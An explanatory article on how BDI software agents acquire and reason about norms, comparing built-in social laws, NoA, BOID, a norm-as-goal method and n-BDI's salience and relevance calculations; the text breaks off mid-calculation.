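# How BDI agents acquire norms: built in, declared or inferred from behaviour

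## BDI agents, norms and open environments

A BDI agent is a computer program that chooses its actions using three kinds of stored data: beliefs (what it takes to be true), desires (states of the world it wants to bring about) and intentions (plans it has committed to carrying out). Many such agents share a space with other agents or people, and shared spaces have norms. A norm is a general rule that sets what certain agents must or must not do under certain conditions, and that an agent can break. A designer may write norms into the agent's program, the agent may receive a message that states them, or it may infer them from how others behave. Research on these routes belongs to the field of normative multi-agent systems, which studies groups of agents governed by norms.

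### The reasoning cycle

A delivery robot enters an office building for the first time with a parcel for room 310. The building requires visitors to sign in at the front desk, a rule we set aside for now. The robot senses the lobby and updates its beliefs to include that it is indoors, on the ground floor. It adopts the goal of delivering the parcel. Its plan library, the set of ready-made plans its programmer supplied, contains one delivery plan that uses the lift and another that uses a ramp. The robot believes the lift is working, so it picks that plan, starts to move and then senses its surroundings again.

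Dignum, Morley and colleagues (2000) write this cycle as a loop in *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents*. Events wait in a queue. They come from outside the agent, from changes in its beliefs, or from a running plan that needs a subgoal. A plan has an invocation condition (the event it responds to), a context condition (the circumstances in which it is usable) and a body (the actions or subgoals to work through). On each turn the interpreter selects events, lists the plans whose invocation conditions match them and whose context conditions the agent believes true, and chooses among those plans. It adds the chosen plans to the agent's intentions and acts on them. Finally it reads in new external events and drops whatever the agent has achieved or can no longer achieve.

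No step in this loop checks for rules. If no plan in the library deals with signing in, the robot will go straight to the lift without ever deciding to break a rule. A norm makes a difference only if it enters the loop as a belief, an event, a goal, a plan or a restriction on which plans the agent may choose.

### The parts of a norm

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright held that a complete prescription indicates who is to do what, in what circumstances, and whether the thing is obligatory, permitted or prohibited. Tina Balke and colleagues take up his list in the collection *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, which Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013) edited. Computer scientists usually add an "or else". Criado Pacheco, in *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, the thesis that sets out the n-BDI agent design, defines a norm with seven parts:

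⟨D, C, T, A, E, S, R⟩

D is the type (obligation, prohibition or permission) and C the action or goal that the norm controls. T is the role it addresses. A and E are the conditions that activate it and end it, S is the sanction for breaking it and R the reward for keeping it. In this notation the front-desk rule comes out roughly as

⟨obligation, signIn(B), visitor, inside(B), not inside(B), escortedOut, none⟩

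where B stands for any building on the site. The rule mentions no particular robot and no particular building. Now robot r7, in the role of visitor, enters building b1. The activation condition is true with B = b1, so the agent puts b1 in place of B throughout and adds the name of the agent concerned:

⟨obligation, signIn(b1), visitor, r7, inside(b1), not inside(b1), escortedOut, none⟩

This is a detached norm, which Criado Pacheco calls an instance: a norm applied to one agent in one situation. It has no variables left, so an agent can check it against the facts. It stays in force until its expiration condition holds, even if the condition that produced it no longer does. This makes no difference for the front-desk rule, because the two conditions are opposites. But if a rule requires anyone who sets off an alarm to file a report, that obligation should still apply after the alarm is silenced.

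*A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, by Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues, uses a slightly different list. Its detached obligation names a subject, a state of the world to bring about, a deadline and a sanction. If the state does not hold when the deadline arrives, a violation has occurred and the system applies the sanction. Without a deadline, the system could not distinguish a robot that has been in the lobby for ten seconds without signing in from one that has ignored the desk all afternoon. An agent violates a prohibition, by contrast, by entering the forbidden state. In GeoSense, a game that Dybalova and colleagues use as their test case, a truck that enters a forbidden area loses 500 points.

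Dignum and colleagues distinguish regular behaviour, norms and obligations with the example of an organisation where everyone starts work at nine. If people arrive then only because they drop their children at school first, the starting time is not a norm. If it has become a standard, they keep to it in the school holidays as well, and a colleague who always arrives at ten may slowly lose standing, though nobody fines him. Once the organisation writes the starting time into its rules and docks pay for lateness, Dignum and colleagues call it an "obligation" and keep "norm" for the unwritten standard. Most of the later literature, including Criado Pacheco's thesis, uses "norm" for both. An observer who saw only the arrivals on a school day could not tell the three cases apart.

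### Institutional facts

The example has so far left out how r7 signs in. Physically, r7 transmits an identification code to a terminal on the desk, and this is a sign-in only because the building's rules make it one. Philosophers call such facts institutional facts. They hold because of a community's rules, as when a raised hand at an auction is a bid. John Searle's formula for the rules that create them is "X counts as Y in context C".

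Criado Pacheco turns the formula into a second kind of norm, a constitutive norm, which consists of an institution, an activation condition, an expiration condition, a brute fact and an institutional fact. In her example, driving at more than 50 km/h in a town in Spain counts as a driving offence. Searle's context C becomes the activation condition and its negation becomes the expiration condition. One advantage is that a single rule can cover different acts. A rule against cheating covers both looking at a book in an exam and looking at another player's hand at cards, because each counts as cheating in its context. The disadvantage is that an agent can know a rule and still be unable to keep it. A robot that has the front-desk norm but no count-as rule for the terminal cannot connect its obligation to any action.

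Count-as rules also determine what an act achieves, whether or not the agent was allowed to do it. Balke and colleagues give the example of a priest whose church forbids him to marry a couple of mixed religion unless they promise to raise their children in the faith. If he marries them without the promise, the church may punish him, but the couple are still married. *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2013) describes how InstAL, a language for specifying institutions, handles such effects in two steps. One relation, based on Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot's work on "counts as", links an event in the world to its meaning in the institution. Another relation specifies which facts begin or cease to hold as a result.

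### Preventing violations and punishing them

The owners of the building could put a gate in front of the lift that opens only after a visitor signs in, which researchers call regimentation. Or they could leave the lift open and have a guard escort out anyone who hasn't signed in, which is called enforcement or sanctioning. In a journal issue also titled *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* and edited by Villata (2018), Natasha Alechina, Mehdi Dastani and Brian Logan compare the drawbacks of the two methods. Regimentation removes much of the agent's autonomy, whether the designer builds the norm into the agent's decision-making or the surrounding system ignores or undoes the offending action. Sanctions leave the agent free to break the norm, but they work only if the system can observe the breach.

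Some systems rely entirely on prevention. Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues report that agents can never violate a norm in ISLANDER, an early tool for specifying electronic institutions. But many norms are hard to enforce this way. Dybalova and colleagues point out that speed bumps, for example, are not an option on a motorway. A barrier on the platform can enforce a prohibition on riding without a ticket, as Balke and colleagues note. Obligations are harder to enforce because they require the agent to act, and nobody can reliably force an autonomous agent to do that. The gate in front of the lift stops r7 from going upstairs until it has signed in, but does not make it sign in.

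Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing "Norms". Norm Internalization and Processing*, argues more broadly that norms are there to give people goals as well as to cut off options. The robot arrived with the goal of delivering a parcel, and the rule is supposed to give it a new goal of visiting the desk. Balke and colleagues argue that the concept of a norm makes little sense where violation is impossible in every conceivable way. That is partly a dispute about a word, and people who build ISLANDER-style institutions can reasonably keep calling their constraints norms. The difference is still practical for a BDI agent, which can only plan around a locked gate, as it would a wall, but has to decide whether to follow a norm it could break.

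### What makes an environment open

If one company built the robot, the building's software and every other machine inside, it could settle all of this before anyone switched the robot on. In an open environment, that is impossible. Agents come and go, so nobody has a final list of them. Their makers have different, sometimes conflicting aims, and nobody can assume in advance how the agents will behave. Norms change as circumstances do. Every agent's knowledge is also partial. Criado Pacheco lists information that is limited and not fully believable, along with norms whose wording can be read in more than one way.

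In an open environment, the building's managers cannot look inside a visiting robot or install a goal in it, so they have to influence it from outside with gates, guards and announcements. The robot's designer does not know which buildings it will visit. Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues conclude in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* that when agents enter settings unknown at design time, somebody must state the norms explicitly, separately from the agent's program, and present them to the agent as rules it can try to adapt to.

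### From programmed norms to represented ones

According to Criado Pacheco, the earliest work on norms for software agents assumed closed and fairly static systems, and researchers programmed the norms directly into the agents' code. In 1995 Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi distinguished between giving an agent a norm as a built-in rule or constraint on how it functions and giving it one as an object in its mind, separate from its beliefs and goals. Conte, Castelfranchi and Frank Dignum then developed the second option in their work on autonomous norm acceptance. Their agent has explicit representations of norms, which influence its actions without dictating them. It must recognise that something is a norm and decide whether to comply, whereas the designer of an agent with built-in norms has already done both.

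Dignum and colleagues gave two reasons against building norms into agents. Norms become obsolete as circumstances change, and an agent may have to deal with agents from other systems that follow different norms. They also objected to using a norm as a simple filter on the agent's goals, because the agent would then obey whenever it could, and they wanted obedience to be a reasoned decision. For example, someone whose department expects her at the weekly seminar may also have promised to make a telephone call at that hour, and she has to decide which to do. Dignum and colleagues therefore proposed that when a norm's condition becomes true, the interpreter should add a new type of event, a "deontic event", to the queue. The agent's plans can respond to it like any other event. The obvious plan does what the norm requires, but an unscrupulous agent might have a different one, such as leaving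 the country.

These arguments from design are good only to the extent that the environment is open. Criado Pacheco grants that norms fixed in advance suit closed systems in which one designer has created all the agents. She also accepts that an institution can often treat its own norms as stable, while an agent moving between institutions sees the norms change. Dignum and colleagues stressed change, but they assumed in their own architecture that the norms were fixed beforehand, and left open how an agent would find out about a new one.

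The word "internalise" causes confusion because writers use it in two senses. The first is getting the norm into the agent's mind. When Criado Pacheco writes that an n-BDI agent internalises an obligation, she means that the agent carries the obligation's consequences into its own desires and other mental states, where they compete with everything else there. In the second sense, which she quotes from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, a person who has internalised a norm conforms to it without external reward or punishment. A robot could hold the front-desk rule in memory but skip the desk after working out that the guard is at lunch. It would have represented the norm without internalising it in the *Britannica*'s sense. "Represent" is the clearer word for the first sense, which leaves "internalise" for the second, the one that experiments on internalised norms concern.

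A norm can be built into an agent, declared to it or inferred by it from behaviour. The designer builds in a norm by turning it into constraints, priorities or plans before the agent runs. An institution or another agent declares a norm by stating it to the agent at run time. For example, the desk terminal transmits "visitors must sign in", and r7 receives this as a percept, a piece of information from outside. An agent infers a norm by observing behaviour, without being told the norm. For example, it sees visitors stop at the desk and the guard turn back one who did not, and concludes that a norm is in force.

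n-BDI and N-Jason, the two designs that put declared norms to work in most detail, are easy to mistake for systems that infer. Criado Pacheco speaks of norm "acquisition", and Lee, Padget and colleagues (2014), in *N-Jason*, of agents that recognise unknown norms at run time. In fact both kinds of agent are recipients. An n-BDI agent gets messages from other agents about the norms in force and decides whether to accept them, and an N-Jason agent gets its obligations from an institution. Neither works out a norm by watching what others do.

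## Writing norms into the agent's program

The quickest way to make r7 sign in is to rewrite its two delivery plans so that each begins with a visit to the front desk. The robot then needs no concept of a norm, because signing in is a step in its chosen plan, just like calling the lift.

Building norms in this way takes the designer little work and has several benefits. She can read and test the plans before the robot leaves the workshop, so she knows what it will do in the lobby. The robot doesn't spend time there working out whether the rule applies to it or what the guard might do. The new plans are also ordinary plans, so any BDI platform that could run the old ones can run them too. In a closed system whose rules hardly ever change, a more sophisticated agent would probably add little.

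Built-in norms vary in how rigid they are. Some designers remove every forbidden option from the program. Others include the option of breaking the norm and leave the choice to the agent.

### Social laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, worked out the most rigid version. One of their examples is a Stanford project that aimed to fill a building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. Nobody could expect one programmer to control all the robots, or to reprogram them whenever one joined or left. If the robots had to negotiate or appeal to a central controller at every encounter, they might do little else. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed that the programmers agree in advance on some restrictions, which they called a social law. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two collide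 head-on and none needs to negotiate.

A social law is a set of pairs (a, φ), at most one for each action. Each pair forbids action a in every state where the sentence φ is true. A legal plan never takes a forbidden action. The designer also chooses "focal" states that agents may need to travel between. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent in the first has a legal plan that is certain to reach the second, whatever the other agents do within the law. A law can fail this test by being too loose, because other agents then get in the way, or by being too strict. For example, forbidding all movement would prevent collisions but also stop robots from reaching their destinations.

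Their main example is a square grid with n rows and n columns, where two robots collide if they are at the same point. The first traffic law sends every robot along one fixed path that snakes through all the points. The robots need no sensors and never collide, but on a 100-by-100 grid a robot may need almost 10,000 steps to reach the point just behind it. A second law assumes that robots can detect others one step away. It lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the original, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and prescribes a route and a waiting time inside each block. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, they still never collide, and a journey that would take a lone robot n steps takes roughly 3n. Each robot still chooses where to go and in what order.

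These results are about the strongest support available for having the designer build norms in. They hold for every possible run of the system, and the designer has them before any robot moves.

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, which means that a proposed law is quick to check but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. They also identify conditions under which the time needed grows only as a polynomial in the number of states. One set of conditions requires that few actions are available in each state, that the number of focal states stays below a fixed limit, and that a short plan with a fully predictable course connects each pair of them. The problem is also tractable if an agent's state splits into components, such as its position and the angle of its arm, and only a few laws affect each component. Because the designer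 solves the problem once, off-line, its complexity limits the size of system for which a designer can hope to compute a law but does not slow down the robots, which plan all the time.

The more serious weakness is that the theorems assume every agent obeys the laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz list this among the assumptions that will be hard to relax, and ask how vulnerable the society would be to rogue agents. Tennenholtz (1998) concedes that when each agent has a different designer, some laws may be irrational to follow. For example, a programmer whose robot is in a hurry could gain by making it ignore the priority rule at junctions, as long as the other robots keep giving way.

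A social law is regimentation inside the program, because the programmer has removed the plans that involve driving on the left. The robot also has no record of the law to help it recognise when another robot breaks it.

### Norms the agent can inspect: NoA and BOID

Two designs from the early 2000s store norms separately from plans, but fix in advance how the norms affect what the agent does.

The first is NoA, short for "normative agent". Kollingbaum and Norman (2003), in *NoA*, describe agents that act because of their norms. An obligation gives the agent a motive, a prohibition restricts its behaviour, and a permission allows it to pursue an activity. For each plan in the agent's library, the programmer states the effects along with the steps. This lets the agent check a plan against its norms before using it. As Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues, in *Norm Refinement*, define the check,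 a plan p is consistent with the agent's norms if

p ∉ T_F, effects(p) ∩ S_F = ∅, and neg_effects(p) ∩ S_O = ∅

T_F is the set of forbidden actions, S_F the set of forbidden states and S_O the set of states the agent is obliged to bring about. A plan passes the check if it is not itself forbidden, produces no forbidden state and does not undo any state the agent is obliged to bring about. An obligation is strongly consistent if every plan that would fulfil it passes the check, weakly consistent if at least one does, and inconsistent if none does.

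Kollingbaum and colleagues apply this to a research institute that must analyse some data for a company. Its contract forbids it to disclose the data or go over budget. A free online service requires users to publish their data, and a commercial service keeps the data private but charges more than the budget allows. Both options fail the check, so the obligation to deliver the analysis is inconsistent. If the company agrees to pay for the commercial service, one option passes and the obligation becomes weakly consistent.

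Criado Pacheco classes the NoA agent as "norm-oriented", meaning that it has no goals of its own, always tries to fulfil all its norms, and breaks one mainly when norms conflict. In Kollingbaum and colleagues' account, the agent keeps plans that fail the check, with a warning attached, and can decide to act against its norms. It can also take on new norms by signing a contract, so the designer need not have supplied all of them. The two accounts are largely compatible, because an agent whose only motives are its obligations is free to break a norm but has little reason to do so unless another norm conflicts with it. The designer does fix the plan library, with its list of effects, and the procedure for checking it.

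BOID is for agents that also have desires. The letters stand for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) is mainly about what happens when these clash. In its most elaborate example, someone intends to go to a conference and would like a good hotel. He is obliged not to spend too much on the trip, which he could manage with a cheap flight and a good hotel or with an expensive flight and a cheap hotel. But he knows the secretary has already booked the expensive flight.

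A BOID agent represents its beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires as rules of the form "if α, then w". It starts with its observations and adds conclusions one at a time. It can apply a rule if α is already among its conclusions and the negation of w is not. When it could apply several rules, it applies the one with the lowest priority number. The designer assigns these numbers so that all the rules in one component come before all the rules in another. The four components can be ordered in 24 ways, six of which put beliefs first. Broersen and colleagues consider only those six, since an agent whose desires override its beliefs is engaged in wishful thinking.

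Suppose the agent processes its beliefs first, then its intentions, obligations and desires. It concludes that it has an expensive ticket and that it is going to the conference. It then applies the obligation not to overspend, feeds this back into its beliefs and concludes that it will stay in a cheap hotel. The desire for a good hotel now contradicts that conclusion, so the agent drops it. If the designer puts desires before obligations, the agent chooses the good hotel first and keeps it. Broersen and colleagues call the first kind of agent social and the second selfish.

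The basic prototype is a short loop in the programming language Prolog. It finds the rules that apply, uses the lowest-numbered one, and repeats until nothing changes. The loop needs little computation, and anyone who has the rules and their order can work out the result by hand.

The fuller version of BOID deals with obligations that follow from a decision. Broersen and colleagues borrow an example from Dignum, Morley and colleagues in which Al is obliged to do one task for Bob and another for Chris, but cannot do both. If he decides against Bob's task, he must tell Bob. Even if the task is trivial, people will think Al unreliable if he doesn't. An agent that compared only the two tasks would miss this consequence. The fuller BOID therefore works out several complete sets of conclusions and then selects one. Broersen and colleagues list half a dozen ways to select, say that all have drawbacks,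 and leave the matter to further research.

Criado Pacheco objects that the order never changes, so the agent treats norms the same way whatever the circumstances, which she thinks suits only controlled environments. In the hotel example, a social agent would choose the cheap hotel whether the good one put it five euros or five hundred euros over budget, unless the designer had written a rule about the difference. Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*, also criticise BOID for handling only obligations. That seems a smaller problem, because a designer can write a prohibition as an obligation to refrain, as Broersen and colleagues do with a smoking ban.

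### Turning a norm into a goal

In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (2026), Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues describe a method in which the designer still writes the norms into the program, but the agent decides how to respond to them. They wanted an agent that could add steps to its plans to comply, knowingly break a norm, or choose a different plan because a norm made the original less attractive. They also wanted the method to work on existing, unmodified BDI platforms. By their comparison, no earlier approach offered all of this.

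Their running example is a norm about train tickets: passengers must have a valid ticket when riding public transport, or else pay a fine. The designer first turns this norm into a goal with three plans. One plan violates the norm, which in this case means doing nothing. The second conforms to it by buying a ticket. The third is for agents to whom the norm does not apply, and also does nothing. The first two have "passenger" as their context condition, and the third has "not a passenger". For a norm that forbids an action, such as making phone calls on the train, the pattern is reversed: the violating plan contains the phone call, and the conforming plan does nothing. (Forbidden states of affairs are harder, because BDI platforms do not look ahead to see which plans would bring them about.)

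The designer then links the agent's plans to the new goal. The link has to go where the agent can still comply. If only the station sells tickets, the link belongs at the point in the public transport plan where the agent is at the station. If tickets are on sale online, the link can go at the start of the plan. For a forbidden action, the designer replaces every occurrence of the action with a link, so the agent cannot make a phone call on the train without first encountering the norm.

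After that, she labels the options with what Winikoff and colleagues call valuings, which are properties that matter to the choice, such as "fast" or "costs as much as a ticket". Finally she defines the agent's preferences between valuings. When the agent has a goal and several usable plans, it looks for the best ones:

best(p) ≡ ¬∃p′ : pref(val(p′), val(p))

A plan is best if the agent prefers no other usable plan for the same goal. The designer can express preferences as numbers but does not have to. The only requirements are that preferences do not form a cycle and that no valuing is preferable to itself. If several plans are best, the platform picks among them in its usual way.

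In Jason, each link takes one line of code, each valuing is a belief, and "best" is a single rule that the designer adds to the plans' context conditions. Jason has features that make this convenient, but Winikoff and colleagues show how to do it without them. For example, the designer can insert the norm's goal as a step before "go to the station".

### The ticket example

The agent has to get to work. It can walk if the distance is short, share a ride, drive if it has a car, or take the train. Sharing a ride costs 3, driving costs 2 and a train ticket costs 1. The expected fine for travelling without a ticket is 1.5, an estimate that combines the size of the fine with the chance of getting caught.

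The agent prefers faster options and, between options of equal speed, the cheaper one. Driving and ride-sharing are fast, the train is medium and walking is slow. If the agent values sustainability, it counts sustainable options as one step faster, so the train ties with the car and the agent chooses between them by cost. Buying a ticket also contributes to a public good, so the agent multiplies the ticket price by a weight that is below 1 if it likes to support public goods and 1 or more if it doesn't.

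An agent that values sustainability, has no car and lives too far away to walk will go by train, and the link brings it to the ticket norm. With a weight of 0.5, the ticket counts as 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is less than the fine of 1.5, so the agent buys one. With a weight of 2, the ticket counts as 2 × 1 = 2, which is more than the fine, so the agent travels without one. The decision changes at a weight of 1.5. An agent that takes the ticket at face value, with a weight of 1, therefore still pays because the fine is higher.

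An agent without the norm would also have travelled without a ticket, but only because it didn't know that it needed one. The agent with a weight of 2 has compared the consequences and accepts the fine. If the expected fine rose above 2, it would buy a ticket.

Suppose the agent now has a car, the weight is 1 and driving is cheaper, at 0.8. Without the norm, the train would appear to cost nothing and the agent would take it. With the norm, the train costs at least 1, because the agent must either buy a ticket or risk the fine. The method passes these costs back along the link to the public transport plan, so the agent can consider them before it sets off. It therefore chooses to drive, which neither follows nor breaks the rule about tickets. More generally, the norm makes this agent drive when driving costs something, but less than both the weighted ticket and the expected fine. At a weight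 of 0.5, the same agent would take the train and buy a ticket, since 0.5 is less than 0.8.

Winikoff and colleagues report these results for a long journey:

| Values sustainability | Has a car | Weight on ticket | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | any | drives |
| no | no | any | shares a ride |
| yes | no | 0.5 | takes the train and buys a ticket |
| yes | no | 2 | takes the train without a ticket |
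| yes | yes, and driving is cheaper | 1 | drives |

In another example, an agent that values sustainability but does not count as a paying passenger takes the train without a ticket and breaks no rule.

Winikoff and colleagues demonstrate all this on one scenario, which shows that the code runs and produces the behaviours they wanted with numbers they chose. They have not measured how much the extra reasoning slows an agent down, and they list a larger system as future work. With four plans for a goal, the agent makes at most twelve comparisons, which is trivial, but the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of plans. The violating plan is labelled with "reputation loss" as well as the fine, but the preference rules use only speed and cost, so reputation loss does not affect the decision.

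The designer can predict the agent's behaviour somewhat less well than she could with a social law. She can't tell from the plans alone whether it will buy a ticket, because that also depends on its preferences. But she wrote those preferences, so she can still draw up a table like the one above before releasing the agent.

### When the rules change

All these designs still face the objection from Dignum, Morley and colleagues that norms go out of date and differ between societies. For example, a robot built to keep to the right would follow the wrong law in Britain. Shoham and Tennenholtz partly agree, saying that designing a law off-line is sometimes infeasible because nobody knows in advance what the agents will be like, or the agents change over time.

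Winikoff and colleagues have a reasonable reply, which is that a change in the norms need not mean much rewriting. Suppose the railway lets children under five travel free, along with people of 65 and over outside peak hours. The designer changes the definition of "passenger", which takes one line:

passenger :- age(N) & N>=5 & (N<65 | peak).

If the railway starts selling tickets on board, she moves the link. If it introduces cheap tickets for people who carry a concession card, she adds a second norm, which needs four plans because an agent can break it in two ways, by travelling with no ticket or by travelling on a concession ticket without the card. Inspectors may be more lenient about a missing card, so the expected fine for that can be lower. The plans for getting to work stay the same apart from the link.

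The method also handles failed plans. In another variation, the agent may work from home at most three days a week and should attend certain meetings in person. It sets out for the office to respect these norms, but the journey fails and makes it late for a meeting. The agent prioritises being on time over attending in person, so it works from home after all and breaks the norm.

These edits are small, but Winikoff and colleagues made them to their own example. It would be more convincing if other programmers had tried the method on a program they had not written. The work could also grow as norms are added. For the concession card, the designer had to exclude cardholders from the definition of "passenger", or the original ticket norm would have applied to them as well. That is easy to spot with two norms, but with fifty she would have to check each new norm against all the old ones.

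When a norm changes, the designer must hear about it, rewrite the program and get the new version to every copy of the agent before the inspector comes round. Winikoff and colleagues leave norms that arrive at run time to future work, since the agent would need to add plans while running. Where norms differ between places, the designer can write in several and give each a condition, so that r7 signs in at one client's buildings and shows a badge at another's. This works for every building whose rules she knew when she wrote the program.

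## How n-BDI agents store and weigh the norms they are told

An n-BDI agent receives a norm in a message from another agent and stores it as data, along with a number for how important the norm is, so it does not need a new program when a norm changes. *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, by Criado, Argente and colleagues, explains the design with a software agent that plays a fireman. The only norm governing its work is that a fireman must abandon a rescue that has become too risky.

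n-BDI's designers accept the usual objections to built-in norms and add one about uncertainty. A machine in the physical world works through sensors and motors, so it never knows its surroundings completely or controls them fully. They argue that earlier designs with explicit norms still relied on the agent seeing the world precisely and its actions having predictable results. Those designs could therefore use a fixed decision procedure, such as BOID's order of priorities, as if someone could work out the best choice for every circumstance in advance.

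The fireman's norm does not suit a fixed procedure. "Too risky" is a matter of degree, the building and the positions of the victims differ from one rescue to the next, and the agent cannot be sure what will happen if it leaves or stays. People in one region may also consider the norm more important than people in another, and their view may change in summer or after a fire that shocked the public.

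n-BDI therefore attaches a number from 0 to 1 to every belief, desire, intention and norm. For beliefs the case is convincing, because an agent that can only believe or disbelieve that a building is risky has to throw away what it knows about the odds. The number on a norm is the norm's salience, which measures how important the norm is in a group. An agent could have graded beliefs about risk and still treat all norms as equally binding. Criado and colleagues want salience as well so that the agent can tell which norms matter less and break those if necessary. Their formulas only partly deliver this.

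### Designs with similar names

Three other designs have almost the same name, including NBDI and ν-BDI. *NBDI*, by Neto, da Silva and de Lucena, describes an agent that keeps norms among its beliefs. It adds up how much obeying a norm would help its desires, does the same for breaking it, and obeys if obeying scores at least as high. *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, by Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, describes ν-BDI (the Greek letter nu is a pun on "new"), in which the agent chooses and adjusts its plans to fit the norms.

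Among the designs with similar names, only N-BDI* descends from n-BDI. Deljoo, van Engers and colleagues designed it for digital marketplaces where organisations share data (*A Normative Agent-based Model for Sharing Data in Secure Trustworthy Digital*). They were inspired by an early version of n-BDI, but their agent gives each plan a utility and picks the plan with the highest. Before acting, it also checks whether it has the institutional power to carry out the plan. Winikoff and colleagues list NBDI and ν-BDI separately in their comparison of norm-aware designs but omit n-BDI, so a reader looking for n-BDI there could easily mistake one of the others for it.

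### The two versions of 2010

*Normative Deliberation in Graded BDI Agents*, by Criado, Argente and Botti, presented the first version as a design for open systems, where agents have limited trust in each other and perceive their environment "opaquely". The agent turned each norm it recognised into inference rules, which produced new beliefs and desires.

In the second version, Criado and colleagues criticised their first for not clearly separating a norm from a detached norm. They also said it turned obligations and prohibitions into desires too simply, since an agent with several roles may have conflicting norms. Their solution was to test how well each detached norm fits with the rest of the agent's mental state.

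The test uses a graph whose points are the agent's norms, detached norms and relevant beliefs. A line between two points has a positive weight if they support each other and a negative weight if they clash. The agent then divides the points into an accepted set and a rejected set. It satisfies a positive line by putting both ends in the same set and a negative line by putting them in different sets. It looks for the division that satisfies the greatest total weight. Only the detached norms in the accepted set influence its desires.

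Suppose r7 is obliged to transmit its identification code, with degree 0.7, and a different client's privacy rule forbids it to, with degree 0.4. The contradiction between the two norms gets a strength of −0.4, the smaller degree with a minus sign. The agent does better by accepting one norm and rejecting the other, and its choice depends on how strongly its beliefs support each. The same test removes expired norms. Bridge rules, which carry conclusions from one part of the agent's mind to another, can add a detached norm but cannot delete one, so evidence that a norm has expired has to count against it in the graph.

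An accepted obligation then raises the agent's desire for the required state to at least the obligation's degree, and lowers its aversion to that state so that desire and aversion add up to no more than 1. For example, if the agent's desire for a state is 0.3 and its aversion is 0.6, an obligation of degree 0.8 raises the desire to 0.8 and lowers the aversion to 0.2.

The 2014 fireman paper drops the coherence graph and replaces its test with a calculation of how willing the agent is to obey. For simplicity, it leaves out norms that conflict with each other. This version is easier to follow and compute, but a designer whose agent faces conflicting norms would still need something like the older test.

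### Contexts and bridge rules

n-BDI extends a graded BDI model by Casali, Godo and Sierra (2010). The model divides the agent's mind into contexts, which are separate stores, each with its own language and rules of inference. The belief context might contain "the gatehouse is risky, 0.5", where the number is the agent's certainty. In the desire context, the number is how much the agent wants something. In the intention context, it depends on the best plan the agent can find for reaching the goal.

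A bridge rule connects contexts. Its premises come from one or more of them and its conclusion goes into another:

if A₁ holds in context C₁ and A₂ holds in context C₂, then add A₃ to context C₃

Criado and colleagues add two contexts. The norm acquisition context stores the norms in force, and the norm relevance context stores the detached norms that those norms currently produce. They took the idea from a psychological theory by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, in which one innate mechanism acquires norms and another keeps a database of them.

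The separation is also practical. The norm about risky rescues may stay in force for years, while the obligation to leave a particular burning building lasts an hour. One norm can also produce many detached norms at once, because the agent creates them for other agents too. Criado and colleagues suggest that this could help the agent predict what its partners will do, but they don't develop the idea.

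The reasoning cycle has three phases. In the perception phase, the agent updates its beliefs, its norms and its detached norms. In the deliberation phase, it decides which detached norms to obey and turns those into desires. In the decision phase, it selects intentions and an action. The new bridge rules belong to the first two phases. The third works as it did in Casali, Godo and Sierra's model, so a norm can influence what the agent does only by becoming a desire.

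### Where the norms come from

The fireman's norm has the seven parts that Criado Pacheco's thesis uses. With B for any building, it reads

⟨obligation, abort(B), fireman, risky(B), fireExtinguished(B), none, none⟩

The 2014 design has no permissions because it treats everything as permitted unless a norm forbids it. It also requires every variable in a norm to appear in the activation condition, so once the agent knows which building is risky, it can fill in all the other parts.

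The agent receives this norm from "experts", other agents that tell it the rules. For the fireman, they could be its instructor in the fire department, its boss at the station and the leader of its brigade. Each message states the norm and the salience that the expert gives it. The agent ignores messages whose validity falls below a threshold, for example because they came over an insecure channel. An expert's new opinion replaces its old one. An expert reports that a norm no longer exists by sending a salience of 0.

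The agent gets its norms only from the experts' messages. If it saw every other fireman run out of a burning building, its store of norms would not change. Criado and colleagues also leave it to the experts to estimate salience, so they explain how the agent uses a salience of 0.75 but not how to arrive at that number.

### From three opinions to one detached norm

Three experts have told the fireman agent about the norm, and they give it saliences of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The second expert clearly disagrees with the other two. The agent reduces its influence by calculating a reliability for each expert, which is 1 minus the average distance between that expert's opinion and the others:

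reliabilityⱼ = 1 − (1/(K − 1)) × Σ |ρⱼ − ρₖ|

K is the number of experts, ρⱼ is expert j's opinion, and the sum runs over all the other experts k. The first expert's opinion differs from the second's by 0.55 and from the third's by 0.05. These differences average 0.3, so the first expert's reliability is 0.7. The second expert's reliability is 1 − (0.55 + 0.6)/2 = 0.425, and the third's is 1 − (0.05 + 0.6)/2 = 0.675.

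The agent then takes an average of the opinions, weighted by reliability. It multiplies each opinion by its expert's reliability, adds up the three products and divides by the sum of the reliabilities, which is 1.8:

salience = (0.525 + 0.085 + 0.54) / 1.8 ≈ 0.64

A plain average would have been 0.58, so the correction is modest. It can also raise a norm's salience just as the norm is being abandoned. Suppose the second expert learns that the fire service has abolished the norm, and lowers its opinion from 0.2 to 0. Its opinion is now even further from the other two, so its reliability falls to 0.225 and the combined salience rises slightly, to 0.65. If this expert is the first to hear the news, the agent will discount its opinion as an outlier until the others hear it too.

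The formula also fails when there is only one expert, because K − 1 is then zero. In the office building, the desk terminal may be r7's only source, so r7's designer would have to add a separate rule for that case. With two experts, both always get the same reliability, so the result is a plain average unless one says 0 and the other says 1. In that case both reliabilities are zero and the formula gives no result.

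The next bridge rule asks whether the norm applies to the present situation. The agent is 0.5 certain that the gatehouse is risky and fully certain that it is acting as a fireman. It multiplies these by the salience:

relevance = 0.64 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.32

The norm relevance context now contains a detached norm with degree 0.32:

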